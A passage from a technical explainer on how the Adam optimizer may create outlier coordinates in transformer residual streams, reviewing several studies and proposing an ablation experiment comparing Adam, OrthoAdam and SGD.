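The minus signs are left out because only the sizes matter here. On the native axes, Adam moves the quiet weight about 1,000 times faster than the noisy one. After the rotation, both axes contain the noise, so Adam can no longer give the quiet weight a larger step. A consistent signal therefore grows fastest when nothing else shares its axis.

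This calculation is not from the papers, but it predicts several of their findings. RMSProp should also produce outliers because it uses the same division by √v. Raising ε should reduce them, and moving the optimizer's axes should move or remove them. The calculation also predicts that a coordinate will have unusually consistent gradients before it becomes an outlier. Researchers could check this by recording gradients throughout training.

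Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their trained Adam models belonged to the outlier coordinates, including weights that write attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. Adam must have given those weights relatively large total updates. Because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature. Deleting BERT's outliers severely damages the model, which suggests that later weights may have come to depend on the outliers even if they began as artefacts.

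He and colleagues focus on the size of the steps. If one update changes an activation s by ηδ, its square changes by

2ηsδ + η²δ².

The first term can be positive or negative, but the second can't be negative. In this breakdown, higher-order terms in the learning rate were the main cause of kurtosis growth, which explains why lower learning rates reduce outliers. This doesn't by itself identify which axes the outliers occupy, so it complements an explanation based on separate scaling.

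De Varda and colleagues suggest that residual-stream coordinates inherit their behaviour from MLP neurons. If so, some features might align with the stream's coordinates even after training with SGD, because activation functions act on each MLP neuron separately under any optimizer. This alignment could be too weak to produce outliers. Kurtosis alone can't distinguish this possibility from an effect of Adam, but applying their matching test to pairs of SGD-trained models would.

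Switching from Adam to SGD partway through training would test whether the special axes persist without Adam. The researchers who trained the TinyStories models expect them to remain, because SGD does not oppose aligned features. If the outliers faded instead, Adam would have to be maintaining them as well as creating them.

### The missing ablation comparison

A limited search found no published study that deletes neurons and random directions in matched models trained with different optimizers. The existing studies compare kurtosis, training speed or accuracy after quantization. These comparisons don't show whether changing the optimizer makes individual coordinates less important.

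To test this directly, a researcher would start several transformers from the same weights and train them with Adam, OrthoAdam and SGD until they reached the same loss. The models would use a single normalization gain so that separate gains for each coordinate don't also favour the native axes. The researcher would then compare the damage from deleting residual-stream coordinates with the damage from deleting random directions, using several replacement values and matching the amount of activation removed.

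If Adam makes these coordinates especially important, the most damaging coordinate deletions should stand out in the Adam models, while the damage curves for coordinate and random-direction deletions should nearly coincide in the SGD models. If OrthoAdam has only moved a large component, deleting that component's direction should still do serious damage, even though deleting any native coordinate does not.

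The same experiment on MLP neurons could turn out differently. Their activation functions favor aligning features with neurons even without Adam, so a gap between neuron and random-direction ablations might remain in all the models. Zhou and colleagues tested types of image classifiers that are usually trained with SGD, which suggests that neurons can matter more than random directions without Adam. Testing both the MLP neurons and the residual stream in the same transformers would show whether the optimizer changes the importance of MLP neurons or mainly affects the residual stream.
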